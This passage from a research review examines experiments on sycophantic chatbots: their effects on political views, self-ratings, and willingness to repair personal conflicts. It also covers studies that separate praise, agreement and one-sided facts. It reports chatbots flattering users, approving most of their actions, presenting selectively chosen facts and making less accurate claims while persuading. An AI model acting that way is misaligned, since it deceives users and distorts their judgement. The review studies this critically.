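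Another possibility is that the default assistant flattered people but also gave them reasons to change their minds, and the two effects cancelled out. Conlon and Schwardmann found some evidence that ordinary assistants do both, since theirs mostly agreed with people but still moved their decisions away from their first inclination. The conversations also changed what participants thought other people would choose. Among people who had started on opposite sides, the guesses of those who chatted were 0.11 standard deviations closer together than the guesses of those who didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that participants treated the conversation as information about what others would do. People who learn that many others disagree with them have a reason to be more moderate, even if the chatbot that told them was also agreeable.

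### Feeling better than average

Most people rate themselves above average on desirable traits, though at most half can be above the median. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, talking to a flattering chatbot about politics strengthened this tendency. Futurism lists the traits as intelligent, moral, empathic, informed, kind and insightful, and reports that the disagreeable chatbot lowered people's self-ratings.

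Some of these changes make sense, since people might reasonably feel better informed after a chatbot agrees with their view of immigration. But a chat about healthcare policy provides almost no evidence about whether someone is kind, so the effect on kindness looks more like a general improvement in how people felt about themselves. Self-enhancement theory predicts this if people take agreement with their opinions as a compliment. The flattering chatbot was also told to affirm the participant's perspective, so some of its replies may have contained direct compliments, which could have raised the ratings on their own.

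Rathje and colleagues found that people's self-ratings rose, but they didn't compare those ratings with measures of how intelligent or well informed people were. The findings therefore don't show that AI leads users into the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people are the most confident in their abilities, although Futurism calls them compelling evidence of this. People with accurate or overly modest opinions of themselves may have contributed to the rise as much as the overconfident did.

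### Chatbots that set out to change a belief

Rathje and colleagues told their disagreeable chatbot to open people up to other perspectives, but other researchers have directly asked chatbots to change people's minds. The best-known example is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, then tried to talk some of them out of the theory over three rounds of messages. The rest, who served as a control group, discussed an unrelated topic with the model.

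The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A 20% fall from a belief rating of 80 out of 100 is 16 points. Even people with deeply held beliefs changed their minds. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and rated almost all of them true.

Sixteen points is much larger than the 2.28 points that Iyer reports for the disagreeable chatbot, but the two figures measure different things. Costello and colleagues selected people who already believed a theory, and measured only movement towards disbelief. Rathje and colleagues included people with moderate views, which could not become much less extreme. The topics also differ, because facts can rebut the claim that the American government planned the September 11 attacks, while someone can accept every statistic in an argument about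 abortion and keep the same moral position.

Costello and colleagues' model also responded to the particular evidence each person had given. If a believer mentions the temperature at which steel melts, the model can explain that steel weakens at lower temperatures, which is more useful than a general warning about conspiracy theories. In a follow-up they circulated in 2025, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people without facts or evidence, and the conversations stopped reducing belief. This suggests that specific evidence accounted for most of the original reduction in belief, and that contradiction alone had little effect.

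Later experiments on elections had similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the American experiment, held before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. When the researchers stopped the Polish chatbot from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

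Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, which used different strategies to persuade them. Instructing a model to provide a lot of information worked best. It was more persuasive than deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning method in which the canvasser listens without judgement and invites people to talk about their own experiences. This suggests that a sympathetic approach cannot replace an argument when a chatbot disagrees with the user.

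But the information didn't have to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Users who get twenty specific claims in a few minutes can't check them all, and may take the quantity as a sign that the chatbot knows the subject. These experiments therefore support the claim that disagreement persuades when it comes with apparent evidence, which is less reassuring than the conspiracy results alone would suggest.

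Arguments from values have had more uneven effects. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from the values of a particular political stance, and the chatbots significantly influenced their attitudes. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that people with moderate views who were open to other arguments seemed more convinced, while people with extreme views could become entrenched in their reasoning when the chatbot disagreed.

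Reactance theory predicts that second pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers present it as an exploratory finding and a prediction for others to test. People who defend themselves vigorously in a transcript may still lower their rating afterwards, and people with extreme views may write more about their reasons. Costello and colleagues' results are evidence against a general rule that strong believers harden their views when a chatbot contradicts them. However, a chatbot that appeals to opposing values might provoke resistance that one offering specific facts does not.

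### Whether a friendlier tone helps

These persuasion trials mainly measured beliefs, attitudes and voting intentions. They show that people can change their minds after a chatbot argues with them, but not whether those people enjoyed the conversation or would choose to have another. Rathje and colleagues measured both liking and opinion, but their disagreeable chatbot had looser aims and was not instructed to address each person's evidence. The persuasive chatbots might also be unpopular, or they might avoid poor ratings if people who receive a good answer to their own argument feel taken seriously.

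Politeness could also explain some of the chatbots' success. Lin and colleagues told them to be positive and respectful, and to begin by gently acknowledging the participant's views. Every chatbot in the experiment had these instructions, so the results cannot show how much politeness contributed. A rude chatbot with the same facts might have persuaded fewer people, or just as many while annoying them more.

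*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment that varied a language model's tone separately from its position. The model was either complimentary or neutral towards the 224 participants, and either adapted its position to theirs or kept its own. Participants felt less reactance when the model adapted to their opinion, which supports the idea that people experience a chatbot's continued opposition as pressure. Adapting increased trust when the model's tone was neutral but reduced it when the model was also complimentary.

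The participants' comments help to explain this. One 22-year-old man, whose model had been neutral in manner, thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" if the user had good arguments. He had apparently taken the change of position as a sign that his reasoning was sound. Agreement was easier to recognise as insincere when it came with compliments. A woman whose model had praised her and adopted her view objected that an AI that always agrees "might not challenge them to think critically". Ten participants complained that the agreeable model argued poorly, affirming what they said without adding support or offering a counterargument.

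## Conversations about personal conflicts and relationship problems

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person isn't there to give their account. Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side. Their paper, published in Science in March 2026, reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them participants read dilemmas, and in the third they chatted about a conflict from their own lives.

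### How often models take the user's side

Before the experiments, the researchers measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done. They collected about 3,000 requests for personal advice and counted the replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action. On average, about 87% of these replies were approving, based on the figures for each model in the October 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues. For human advisers (Reddit users and professional columnists), the share was 39%.

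The Science article says that AI approved "49% more often" than humans overall, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says models are 49% more likely to affirm people. Both understate the gap, because 49 is the difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models approved more than twice as often as the humans did.

These percentages leave out the many replies that took no clear position. When those are included, GPT-4o explicitly approved of the user's action in 19% of its replies, compared with 12% for humans, and explicitly disapproved in 2%, compared with 19% for humans. The main difference was therefore that GPT-4o almost never told people they had behaved badly. The researchers' own university describes this as a lack of "tough love" (Stanford, 2026).

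The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The verdict on Reddit was that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models' responses supported the poster 51% of the time.

### Two experiments with written dilemmas

In the first experiment, 804 people each read one of four posts from the same forum and imagined that they had written it. In one, a man told his parents at Christmas that his wife was six weeks pregnant, while they were at the home of his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. In another, a woman called her sister delusional for asking her 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner. The top commenter on each post had said the author was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the author.

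Some participants then read GPT-4o's reply. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to condemn the author, using the arguments from the top comment. The flattering reply told the expectant father that he "should not feel guilty" for wanting to celebrate his happy news. The other reply told him "Your actions were poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity might be why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The researchers call this second reply non-sycophantic, but it is a fairly harsh rebuke.

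Participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated from 1 to 7 how right their behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

The second experiment, with 801 people, reused the neutrally worded replies from the first. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. The table shows, in scale points, how the flattering groups differed from the critical groups in these two experiments and in the live chat. The figures for the first experiment cover only the neutrally worded replies.

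| Outcome | Dilemmas, varying tone (804 people) | Dilemmas, varying label (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
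| Wish to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgement of their own behaviour were very large. In the first experiment, the difference in feeling in the right corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 1.3, estimated from the confidence intervals and assuming equal group sizes. But participants had no stake in these disputes and no memories of them. Someone who has just read about a stranger's dispute has little besides the chatbot's reply to base a judgement on, and may treat it as the correct answer.

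Participants' messages followed the same pattern. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The instructions in the first experiment asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly repeat the rating. Participants were also apologising to a character in a story, which had no consequences for them.

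### The live chat about a real conflict

For the third experiment, the researchers looked for people who had been through a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as upsetting a sibling by not inviting them to a party or upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show. They recruited 1,713 people, turned away 881 who had no such conflict, and had 800 left after an attention check. Each participant described their conflict to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds.

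The researchers instructed the flattering version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the critical version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an action unless the user asked about it. The critical chatbot was therefore not allowed to urge people to apologise unprompted, which would have been a trivial explanation for any difference in their willingness to apologise.

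After the chat, people who had talked to the flattering version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. These differences (d of about 0.6 and 0.3) were much smaller than in the written dilemmas. People know far more about their own conflicts than a chatbot does and have had time to make up their minds. Some may also have apologised long ago, which would leave them with little to repair.

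The type of conflict mattered at least as much as the chatbot. People who had left someone out were 0.67 points more willing to make amends than people who had interfered in someone else's business. This difference was larger than the one between the two chatbots.

The critical chatbot also did not convince most people that they had behaved badly. Its users rated their own behaviour at about 4.2 on average, just on the "right" side of the midpoint. The researchers did not report ratings from before the chat, so it is unclear whether criticism lowered this average, flattery raised the other group's, or both.

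Flattery may have worked partly by keeping attention on the user. The flattering chatbot mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical one mentioned this far more often. But it is hard to explain why someone's behaviour was wrong without mentioning the person it hurt, so the instructions made this difference almost inevitable. Cheng and colleagues did not vary perspective-taking separately from approval, though Ibrahim and colleagues later measured blame and perspective-taking against an even-handed chatbot.

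### Liking and the wish to return

Participants thought the flattering replies were better and trusted their source more. On average, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the AI again for similar questions, in both the first experiment and the live chat. In the live chat, this was 0.61 points higher than the average rating among people who had talked to the critical chatbot. The 13% is a difference in average ratings, not in the number of people who would return, and participants didn't have to act on their answers.

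In the live chat, the effects of flattery on quality, trust and the wish to return were each about d = 0.3, and the effect on feeling in the right was about twice as large. Flattery changed what people thought of their own behaviour more than what they thought of the chatbot. A company that tracked only satisfaction scores would see only the smaller effect.

#### A warmer tone

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. GPT-4o rewrote each one in the style of a close friend. The warm version of the criticism, for example, began "Hey there" and ended by assuring the user of support. Tone had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to make amends, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect. With a neutral tone, flattery raised feelings of being in the right by 2.07 points, and a warm tone changed this effect by between −0.51 and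 +0.38 points.

Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that "it made no difference" when they made the delivery more neutral, according to Hutch Post. Tone didn't change people's judgements about the dispute, but it did seem to affect how they judged the adviser. According to the preprint, flattery increased trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when the tone was neutral and not at all when it was warm, because warmth made the critical AI seem more trustworthy and the flattering one less so. Flattery also increased people's wish to return to the AI by 0.83 points when the tone was neutral, but by only 0.26 when it was warm.

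This fits the finding in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* that users trusted a model less when it both adopted their opinion and complimented them. People may become suspicious of a chatbot that is friendly and also agrees with them. They may also forgive criticism more easily from a chatbot that sounds like a friend, in which case developers could make honest advice more popular by giving it in a friendlier tone, without changing its content.

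This evidence is tentative, however. The preprint and the Science article assign one of the estimates to different outcomes, although the preprint's averages fit its own version. After correcting for the number of tests, the article reports a significant effect of tone only on trust in integrity, so the smaller advantage in the wish to return could be due to chance.

#### A human or AI label

In the second experiment, people trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more when the reply was labelled as written by a person, a larger effect than that of flattery. They also rated the same words as higher quality and were more willing to return to the adviser. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

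In this case people liked one adviser better than another but were no more influenced by it. Participants trusted the AI less than the supposed human, but its approval affected them about as much. This casts doubt on the idea that telling users they are talking to an AI would protect them from flattery.

#### Whether people noticed

The evidence that people failed to notice the flattery is weaker than some news reports imply. The preprint bases its claim that both chatbots seemed equally objective on participants' written impressions, not on a rating scale. In those impressions, 7% of participants called the AI objective, fair or unbiased after flattery and 8% did so after criticism, which was not a significant difference.

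Some people mistook approval for neutrality, such as the participant who praised "helpful guidance free from bias". But more than nine in ten wrote nothing about whether the AI was objective, and some of them may have noticed that it was on their side but not mentioned it.

In the second experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Cheng and colleagues conclude that appearing objective amplifies the effect of flattery. But people may also have considered the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how objective the adviser appears before people read the reply.

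### Approval compared with criticism

All these results compare unconditional approval with unconditional disapproval. The critical chatbot had instructions to be polite but to treat every user as morally in the wrong. If a man had skipped a party because he was ill, it would have found his absence unjustified. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, which suggests that a neutral group would be difficult to create for this kind of conversation. If a friend hears a confession and replies only with practical suggestions, most people would conclude that the friend saw nothing wrong.

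The live-chat experiment is more realistic than the one using written dilemmas, but it gives weaker grounds for saying that flattery made people's judgement worse. In the written dilemmas, the top commenters had judged the author to be in the wrong, so there was some outside standard by which the flattering replies were mistaken. For the live chats, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. Some of those participants were presumably in the right, and the critical chatbot may have talked them into apologies they didn't owe.

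The comparison still matters in practice if ordinary assistants already behave like the flattering chatbot. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live experiment up to a given point and had them write the next reply. Both approved of users' actions about as often as the flattering chatbot did. But the conversations already contained replies from the experimental chatbots, which the models may have imitated. Having each model discuss the conflict from the beginning would have avoided this problem.

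If ordinary assistants approve this readily, making them more validating would add little to a conversation about a relationship, because they are already almost as validating as they can be. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiment, by contrast, the default GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme participants' views were, while the flattering version did. A model may try to balance the two sides of an argument about gun control but have only one side to work from when one person describes a quarrel.

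### The case for friction and the case for comfort

*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary by the psychologist Anat Perry that Science published alongside Cheng and colleagues' experiments, warns that flattering AI distorts people's social judgements and behaviour. Neuroscience News describes social friction as disagreement and taking other people's perspectives, and reports the concern that people need it for moral growth. For example, a friend who hears about the Christmas announcement might point out that the sister-in-law had just lost a baby. This is uncomfortable to hear, but it teaches the speaker something about how his behaviour looks to others.

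Cheng and colleagues' results support part of this argument. After a single conversation, people who had received approval were less willing to make amends than people who had received criticism. The claim about moral growth concerns what people learn over years of disagreements, so an experiment that ends with the chat can't test it.

The critical chatbot is also a poor example of useful disagreement. A good friend objects when there is a reason to, and may know both people involved. A chatbot that finds fault with everyone responds the same way to a cruel act and a harmless one, so users can't learn the difference from it.

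Many people turn to a chatbot because they are upset and want comfort more than a verdict. A researcher named Siddals interviewed people who had used chatbots this way and, according to PsyPost, found that they valued emotional support in a "judgement-free space". One user recreated a healing conversation with an estranged parent to work through guilt. The interviews relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, so they show what people valued but not whether using the chatbots made them better off.

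In separate research that PsyPost also describes, people felt closer to a chatbot when it responded supportively to something personal they had told it. Validation may make people like a chatbot partly because it makes them feel understood after they have made themselves vulnerable.

A chatbot can comfort a user without approving of their behaviour, though. For example, it can say that being left out must have hurt without adding that it was fine to retaliate. Cheng and colleagues instructed both their chatbots to acknowledge people's feelings where appropriate, and varied only whether the chatbot defended the user's actions. Their results are therefore evidence against approving of everything a user does, but provide little evidence against sympathy.

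Some people need to hear that they acted rightly. A chatbot could harm someone who feels guilty about leaving a violent partner if it treats the decision as unjustified. To avoid causing distress, the researchers used only low-stakes conflicts and excluded cases such as physical abuse, so their findings don't extend to people in that situation.

Other experiments have measured whether people feel better after the conversation ends. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study that randomly assigned students to text a chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student they didn't know, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. The researchers had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Only texting another student reduced loneliness over time.

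One of the researchers told 404 Media that people feel less lonely right after talking to an AI, but she compared this to eating candy, which is pleasant in the moment and can be harmful in large amounts. Most flattery experiments rely on ratings taken at the end of a chat, which would measure the pleasure but not whether it lasted.

A chatbot can also challenge people without leaving them feeling worse. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called overit, which questions people's beliefs about a relationship that has ended. After seven days, a single session had reduced distress more than filling in the assessments alone. An exploratory questionnaire suggested that a smaller advantage remained after a month.

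Participants also rated overit well for empathy and trust, although some found its directness uncomfortable. It followed a structured therapeutic method to help them, whereas Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot condemned what people had done. The comparison group had no conversation, so the trial can't show whether questioning people's beliefs helped more than sympathy would have.

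## Separating praise, agreement and one-sided facts

A chatbot instructed to flatter usually compliments users, agrees with their opinions and gives only reasons that support those opinions. If people enjoy the conversation and leave with firmer views, any of these could be the cause, so some researchers have varied them separately. They distinguish a chatbot's stance (its position on what the user has said) from its manner (how warmly or admiringly it expresses that position). "You're right" and "What a thoughtful point, you're right" express the same stance in different manners.

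These experiments use factorial designs, in which researchers vary two features and test every combination, so two features with two versions each give four groups. The design shows what each feature does and whether the effect of one depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, compliments and agreement interact if people like compliments from a chatbot that disagrees with them but distrust compliments from one that agrees.

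### Approval with and without facts

The third experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* tested whether flattering chatbots change people's views by approving of them or by informing them. According to Hedrih, 1,183 people took part, and the chatbots ran on GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Some chatbots were flattering and others disagreeable. Some of each kind supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or only disagreed.

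Rathje and colleagues concluded that flattering chatbots affected extremity and certainty by presenting one-sided facts, and affected enjoyment by validating users. The table shows the pattern this implies. Their conclusion covers only flattering chatbots, so the extremity and certainty entries for disagreeable chatbots assume that one-sided facts work the same way whether they support or oppose the user's view.

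| Chatbot | What it offers | Enjoyment | Extremity and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, with facts | Approval and facts for the user's side | Higher | Rise |
| Flattering, without facts | Approval only | Higher | Little or no rise |
| Disagreeable, with facts | Objections and facts for the other side | Lower | Fall |
| Disagreeable, without facts | Objections only | Lower | Little or no fall |

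Rathje and colleagues' result fits the trials on conspiracy theories and elections, in which chatbots that opposed people's views persuaded much less without facts. It suggests that facts matter just as much when a chatbot takes the user's side.

A chatbot can mislead people with true facts. Suppose that of ten good studies of a gun law, six found that it reduced deaths and four found no effect. A flattering chatbot could tell a supporter only about the six and an opponent only about the four. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a Bayesian model to show how evidence selected this way can make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth.

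The conclusion depends partly on whether the no-facts chatbots withheld facts. Withholding them is difficult for a language model, because agreeing with someone often means endorsing a factual claim. If a user writes that background checks keep guns away from violent people, a chatbot that replies "Yes, they do" has endorsed that claim without adding any facts. But such replies would make the two flattering chatbots more alike, so the experiment would underestimate the effect of facts.

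A bigger concern is that a chatbot that supplies facts probably also writes longer replies and sounds more expert than one that only approves. Either difference could make people more certain. Researchers could check this by counting the words and checkable claims in each transcript. They could also add a chatbot that gives equally long replies full of irrelevant facts.

The conclusion also needs a test of the interaction, which checks whether the difference between flattery's effect with facts and its effect without them is larger than chance would produce. Finding a significant effect with facts and no significant effect without them is not enough to show that the facts made the difference. The two effects could be almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

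An experiment of this size would probably detect the interaction if stance had no effect without facts. By Iyer's figures, the flattering and disagreeable groups in the first experiment ended about 5 points apart in extremity. In the third experiment, five equal groups, including an off-topic control, would have about 237 people each. If the same gap appeared there only when the chatbots supplied facts, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the test would detect the interaction about 97% of the time. If the chatbots without facts produced half the gap, it would detect the interaction only about half the time. The experiment was therefore better suited to showing that facts matter than to measuring the effect of approval without them. Hedrih describes the facts as the primary cause, which leaves room for approval to have a smaller effect.

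The finding on enjoyment can't show whether people missed the approval or disliked the disagreement, because there was no default assistant or even-handed chatbot for comparison. It does suggest that people's enjoyment of the flattering chatbots did not depend on learning facts from them.

### Agreement without flattery

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested agreement without instructing the chatbot to praise or validate anyone. They had GPT-5 argue one side of a question regardless of the participant's view, so it agreed with some people by chance. Their 1,000 participants, a representative sample from the United Kingdom, each spent three to five minutes discussing one of five questions, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment or whether the rich should pay more tax. The chatbot took the participant's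 side with 447 people and the opposite side with 428. The rest had no clear opinion.

The advantage of this design over telling a chatbot to agree with everyone is that the same instructions produced arguments that supported one participant's view and opposed another's. If people rate the chatbot higher when it shares their view, this is unlikely to be because its arguments were better or its tone was more polite when it agreed.

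Eder and colleagues also varied the chatbot's personality. It behaved like an extrovert with about half the participants and like an introvert with the others, and a questionnaire measured how extroverted the participants were. The researchers predicted in their preregistration that people would prefer extroverted chatbots, chatbots with a personality like their own and chatbots that shared their opinion. They also expected these chatbots to change more minds.

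The table shows the results for extroversion and for shared opinions. The middle column compares averages, with ratings on five-point scales. The last column gives the correlation between each outcome and sharing the chatbot's opinion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Where two figures appear, the first is for chatbots that argued for the motion and the second for those that argued against it.

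| Outcome | Extroverted vs introverted chatbot | Correlation with sharing its opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.90 vs 3.82, not significant | 0.23 and 0.20 |
| Trust | 3.42 vs 3.37, not significant | 0.29 and 0.24 |
| Satisfaction | 3.60 vs 3.37, not significant | 0.22 and 0.14 |
| Warmth | 3.42 vs 3.03, significant | 0.26 |
| How persuasive it seemed | 3.63 vs 3.58, not significant | 0.27 and 0.25 |
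| Actual movement towards its side | 0.20 vs 0.20, not significant | −0.19 and −0.10 |

People gave higher ratings on all five scales to chatbots that shared their opinion, as the researchers had predicted. Extroverted chatbots scored significantly higher only on warmth. The prediction about matching personalities failed, because introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a partner that didn't take the lead. In the older experiment with dominant and submissive text programs, people had preferred the program that resembled them.

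The chatbot's stance therefore affected ratings more than its personality did. Stance may not always matter more than manner, though, because an extroverted chatbot is sociable and talkative but doesn't necessarily pay compliments.

The data could also help settle whether agreement attracts people or disagreement repels them, the question that divided Byrne and Rosenbaum. If agreement attracts people, those who strongly share the chatbot's view should rate it higher than neutral people do. But Eder and colleagues fitted one straight line through the whole range of opinions, which assumes that agreement raises ratings as much as disagreement lowers them.

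People can also feel some resistance to a chatbot that merely declines to take sides. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang compared a chatbot that adapted to each person's view of driverless cars with an even-handed one that gave pros and cons throughout. They measured this resistance, called reactance, by asking how irritated, angry, annoyed or disturbed people felt and whether they had looked for flaws in the replies. Reactance was significantly higher with the even-handed chatbot, averaging 2.75 against 2.09 for the adapting one. But annoyance was generally low, as the average answer to the questions about anger was 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 7. Compliments from the chatbot made no significant difference to reactance.

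### What seems persuasive and what changes minds

In Eder and colleagues' experiment, people found chatbots that agreed with them more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. The researchers had expected agreeing chatbots both to seem more persuasive and to change opinions more.

On average, people moved 0.2 points towards the chatbot's side, on a scale from −2 to 2. This is good evidence of persuasion because the chatbot's side was chosen at random. Changes of opinion unrelated to its arguments would have been about as likely to go against the chatbot as towards it.

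The evidence that disagreeing chatbots persuaded more is weaker. Answers to opinion questions contain some random error, so people who give an unusually strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time (regression to the mean). Suppose a woman mildly favours space exploration but happens to give strongly favourable answers before the chat. If her second answers are closer to her usual view, she will seem to have moved towards a chatbot that argued against space exploration, or away from one that argued for it. An off-topic control would have shown how much people's answers change when they hear no arguments on the subject.

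People who already agree with a chatbot may also have less room to move towards its position. Eder and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale. They think it more likely that language models are unusually effective at persuading people who disagree with them, as in the conspiracy experiment.

When people call a chatbot persuasive, they may mean only that it argued well, and people tend to think arguments for their own side are good. A company that asked users which of these chatbots was more persuasive would have ranked them wrongly. Researchers need to measure opinions before and after the conversation, because people may not know what influenced them.

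Sun and Wang also measured opinions before and after, and found no significant average change. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, but they also calculated the share of people who kept their initial attitude or moved further in the same direction. This share was 73% when the chatbot adapted in a neutral manner and 68% when it adapted with compliments. For the even-handed chatbot, it was 57% with a neutral manner and 60% with compliments.

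These percentages suggest that agreement helped people hold on to their views, but the evidence is weak. The measure counts people whose views didn't change as reinforced. If the four groups were equal in size, each would have at most 56 people, and even the largest gap, between 73% and 57%, would fall just short of statistical significance. The average change reported alongside these percentages was slightly larger for the even-handed chatbot, at 0.45 compared with 0.34 to 0.40. Sun and Wang call the analysis exploratory and advise caution about the size of the effect.

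### Compliments from a chatbot that agrees

Sun and Wang mainly asked whether compliments make agreement more or less convincing. They chose driverless cars as the topic because opinions were fairly evenly divided. In a pretest, 45% of people viewed the cars positively and 40% negatively, whereas 70% of responses on climate change leaned the same way.

Every chatbot began with a neutral overview of benefits and concerns and asked for the participant's opinion. The adapting version then gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, while the even-handed version kept presenting both. Participants could therefore notice the adapting chatbot shift towards their view, a clue that people don't get when a chatbot agrees from its first message.

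Sun and Wang then measured perceived authenticity, or how genuine the chatbot seemed. Participants rated whether its replies felt artificial or seemed insincere, and whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". The table shows the averages on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more authentic.

| Stance | Complimentary manner | Neutral manner |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the participant's view | 3.55 | 4.09 |
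| Gives pros and cons throughout | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Adapting its stance to the user's lowered the chatbot's perceived authenticity by 0.48 points when it gave compliments and raised it by 0.38 points when its manner was neutral. The interaction between stance and manner was significant (p = 0.033), but neither difference is clearly significant by itself. Sun and Wang describe the drop with compliments as significant, but it is only about 1.7 of their reported standard errors from zero, and the usual threshold is about 2. The rise with a neutral manner is about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that compliments change how people see agreement, but it doesn't firmly show that agreement seems fake with compliments or more genuine without them.

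Sun and Wang's explanation is that people accept a single friendly signal without much thought, but look for a motive when they get several at once. Someone who hears only agreement can easily assume that the chatbot found the argument convincing. If the chatbot also praises them in every message, it seems more likely to be agreeing just to please them.

The same reasoning explains why compliments did less harm when the chatbot stayed even-handed. A chatbot that praises users but also gives them reasons to doubt their view is clearly not just trying to please them. Thirteen participants liked that the chatbot offered other viewpoints while acknowledging their own. A 46-year-old woman was glad that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

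A low score on the authenticity scale may reflect two different complaints. People could have rated the even-handed chatbot with a neutral manner low because it sounded like a machine, and the adapting chatbot with compliments low because it seemed insincere. Average scores for each question would show whether this happened. However, people who found the replies artificial usually found them insincere as well.

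#### From authenticity to trust

Sun and Wang's conclusion about trust is less direct than their conclusion about authenticity. They inferred an effect on trust from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case authenticity. Stance and manner together affected how authentic people thought the chatbot was, and people who thought it more authentic also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

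But participants answered the questions about authenticity and trust in the same survey after the chat. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might rate both highly, even if authenticity did nothing to increase trust. The researchers randomly assigned stance and manner but could not assign how authentic a chatbot seemed to each person.

Compliments also increased social presence, the sense of dealing with another person, from 3.56 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale, and people who felt more of it trusted the chatbot more. Praise may therefore build trust by making a chatbot seem more human, but undermine it if the chatbot also agrees with everything the user says. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warmer tone affected how much people trusted the AI's integrity but not how they judged their own behaviour.

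#### How cleanly the experiment separated them

The complimentary chatbots' instructions included the sample phrase "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement as well as praise. An even-handed chatbot following these instructions could have told someone they were absolutely right and then explained why they might be wrong. The neutral chatbots also had to write in a professional style, so they were more formal as well as less complimentary. Sun and Wang acknowledge this and suggest that later studies measure formality, warmth and praise separately.

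Participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly higher than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81) on a scale that averaged ratings for words such as "warm", "friendly" and "polite". This gap of 0.16 points was much smaller than the 0.70 found in a pretest with 98 people. The neutral chatbots may have scored high because their replies were polite even without praise. But if participants hardly noticed the compliments, it is surprising that compliments reversed the effect of agreement on authenticity. This is another reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

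The adapting chatbot also had to emphasise whatever facts supported the participant's opinion. Sun and Wang could therefore separate agreement from compliments, but not from one-sided evidence. Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation, but not compliments from agreement. To separate all three, researchers would need eight groups, one for each combination of agreement or even-handedness, praise or no praise, and selected or balanced facts.

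### What onlookers count as flattery

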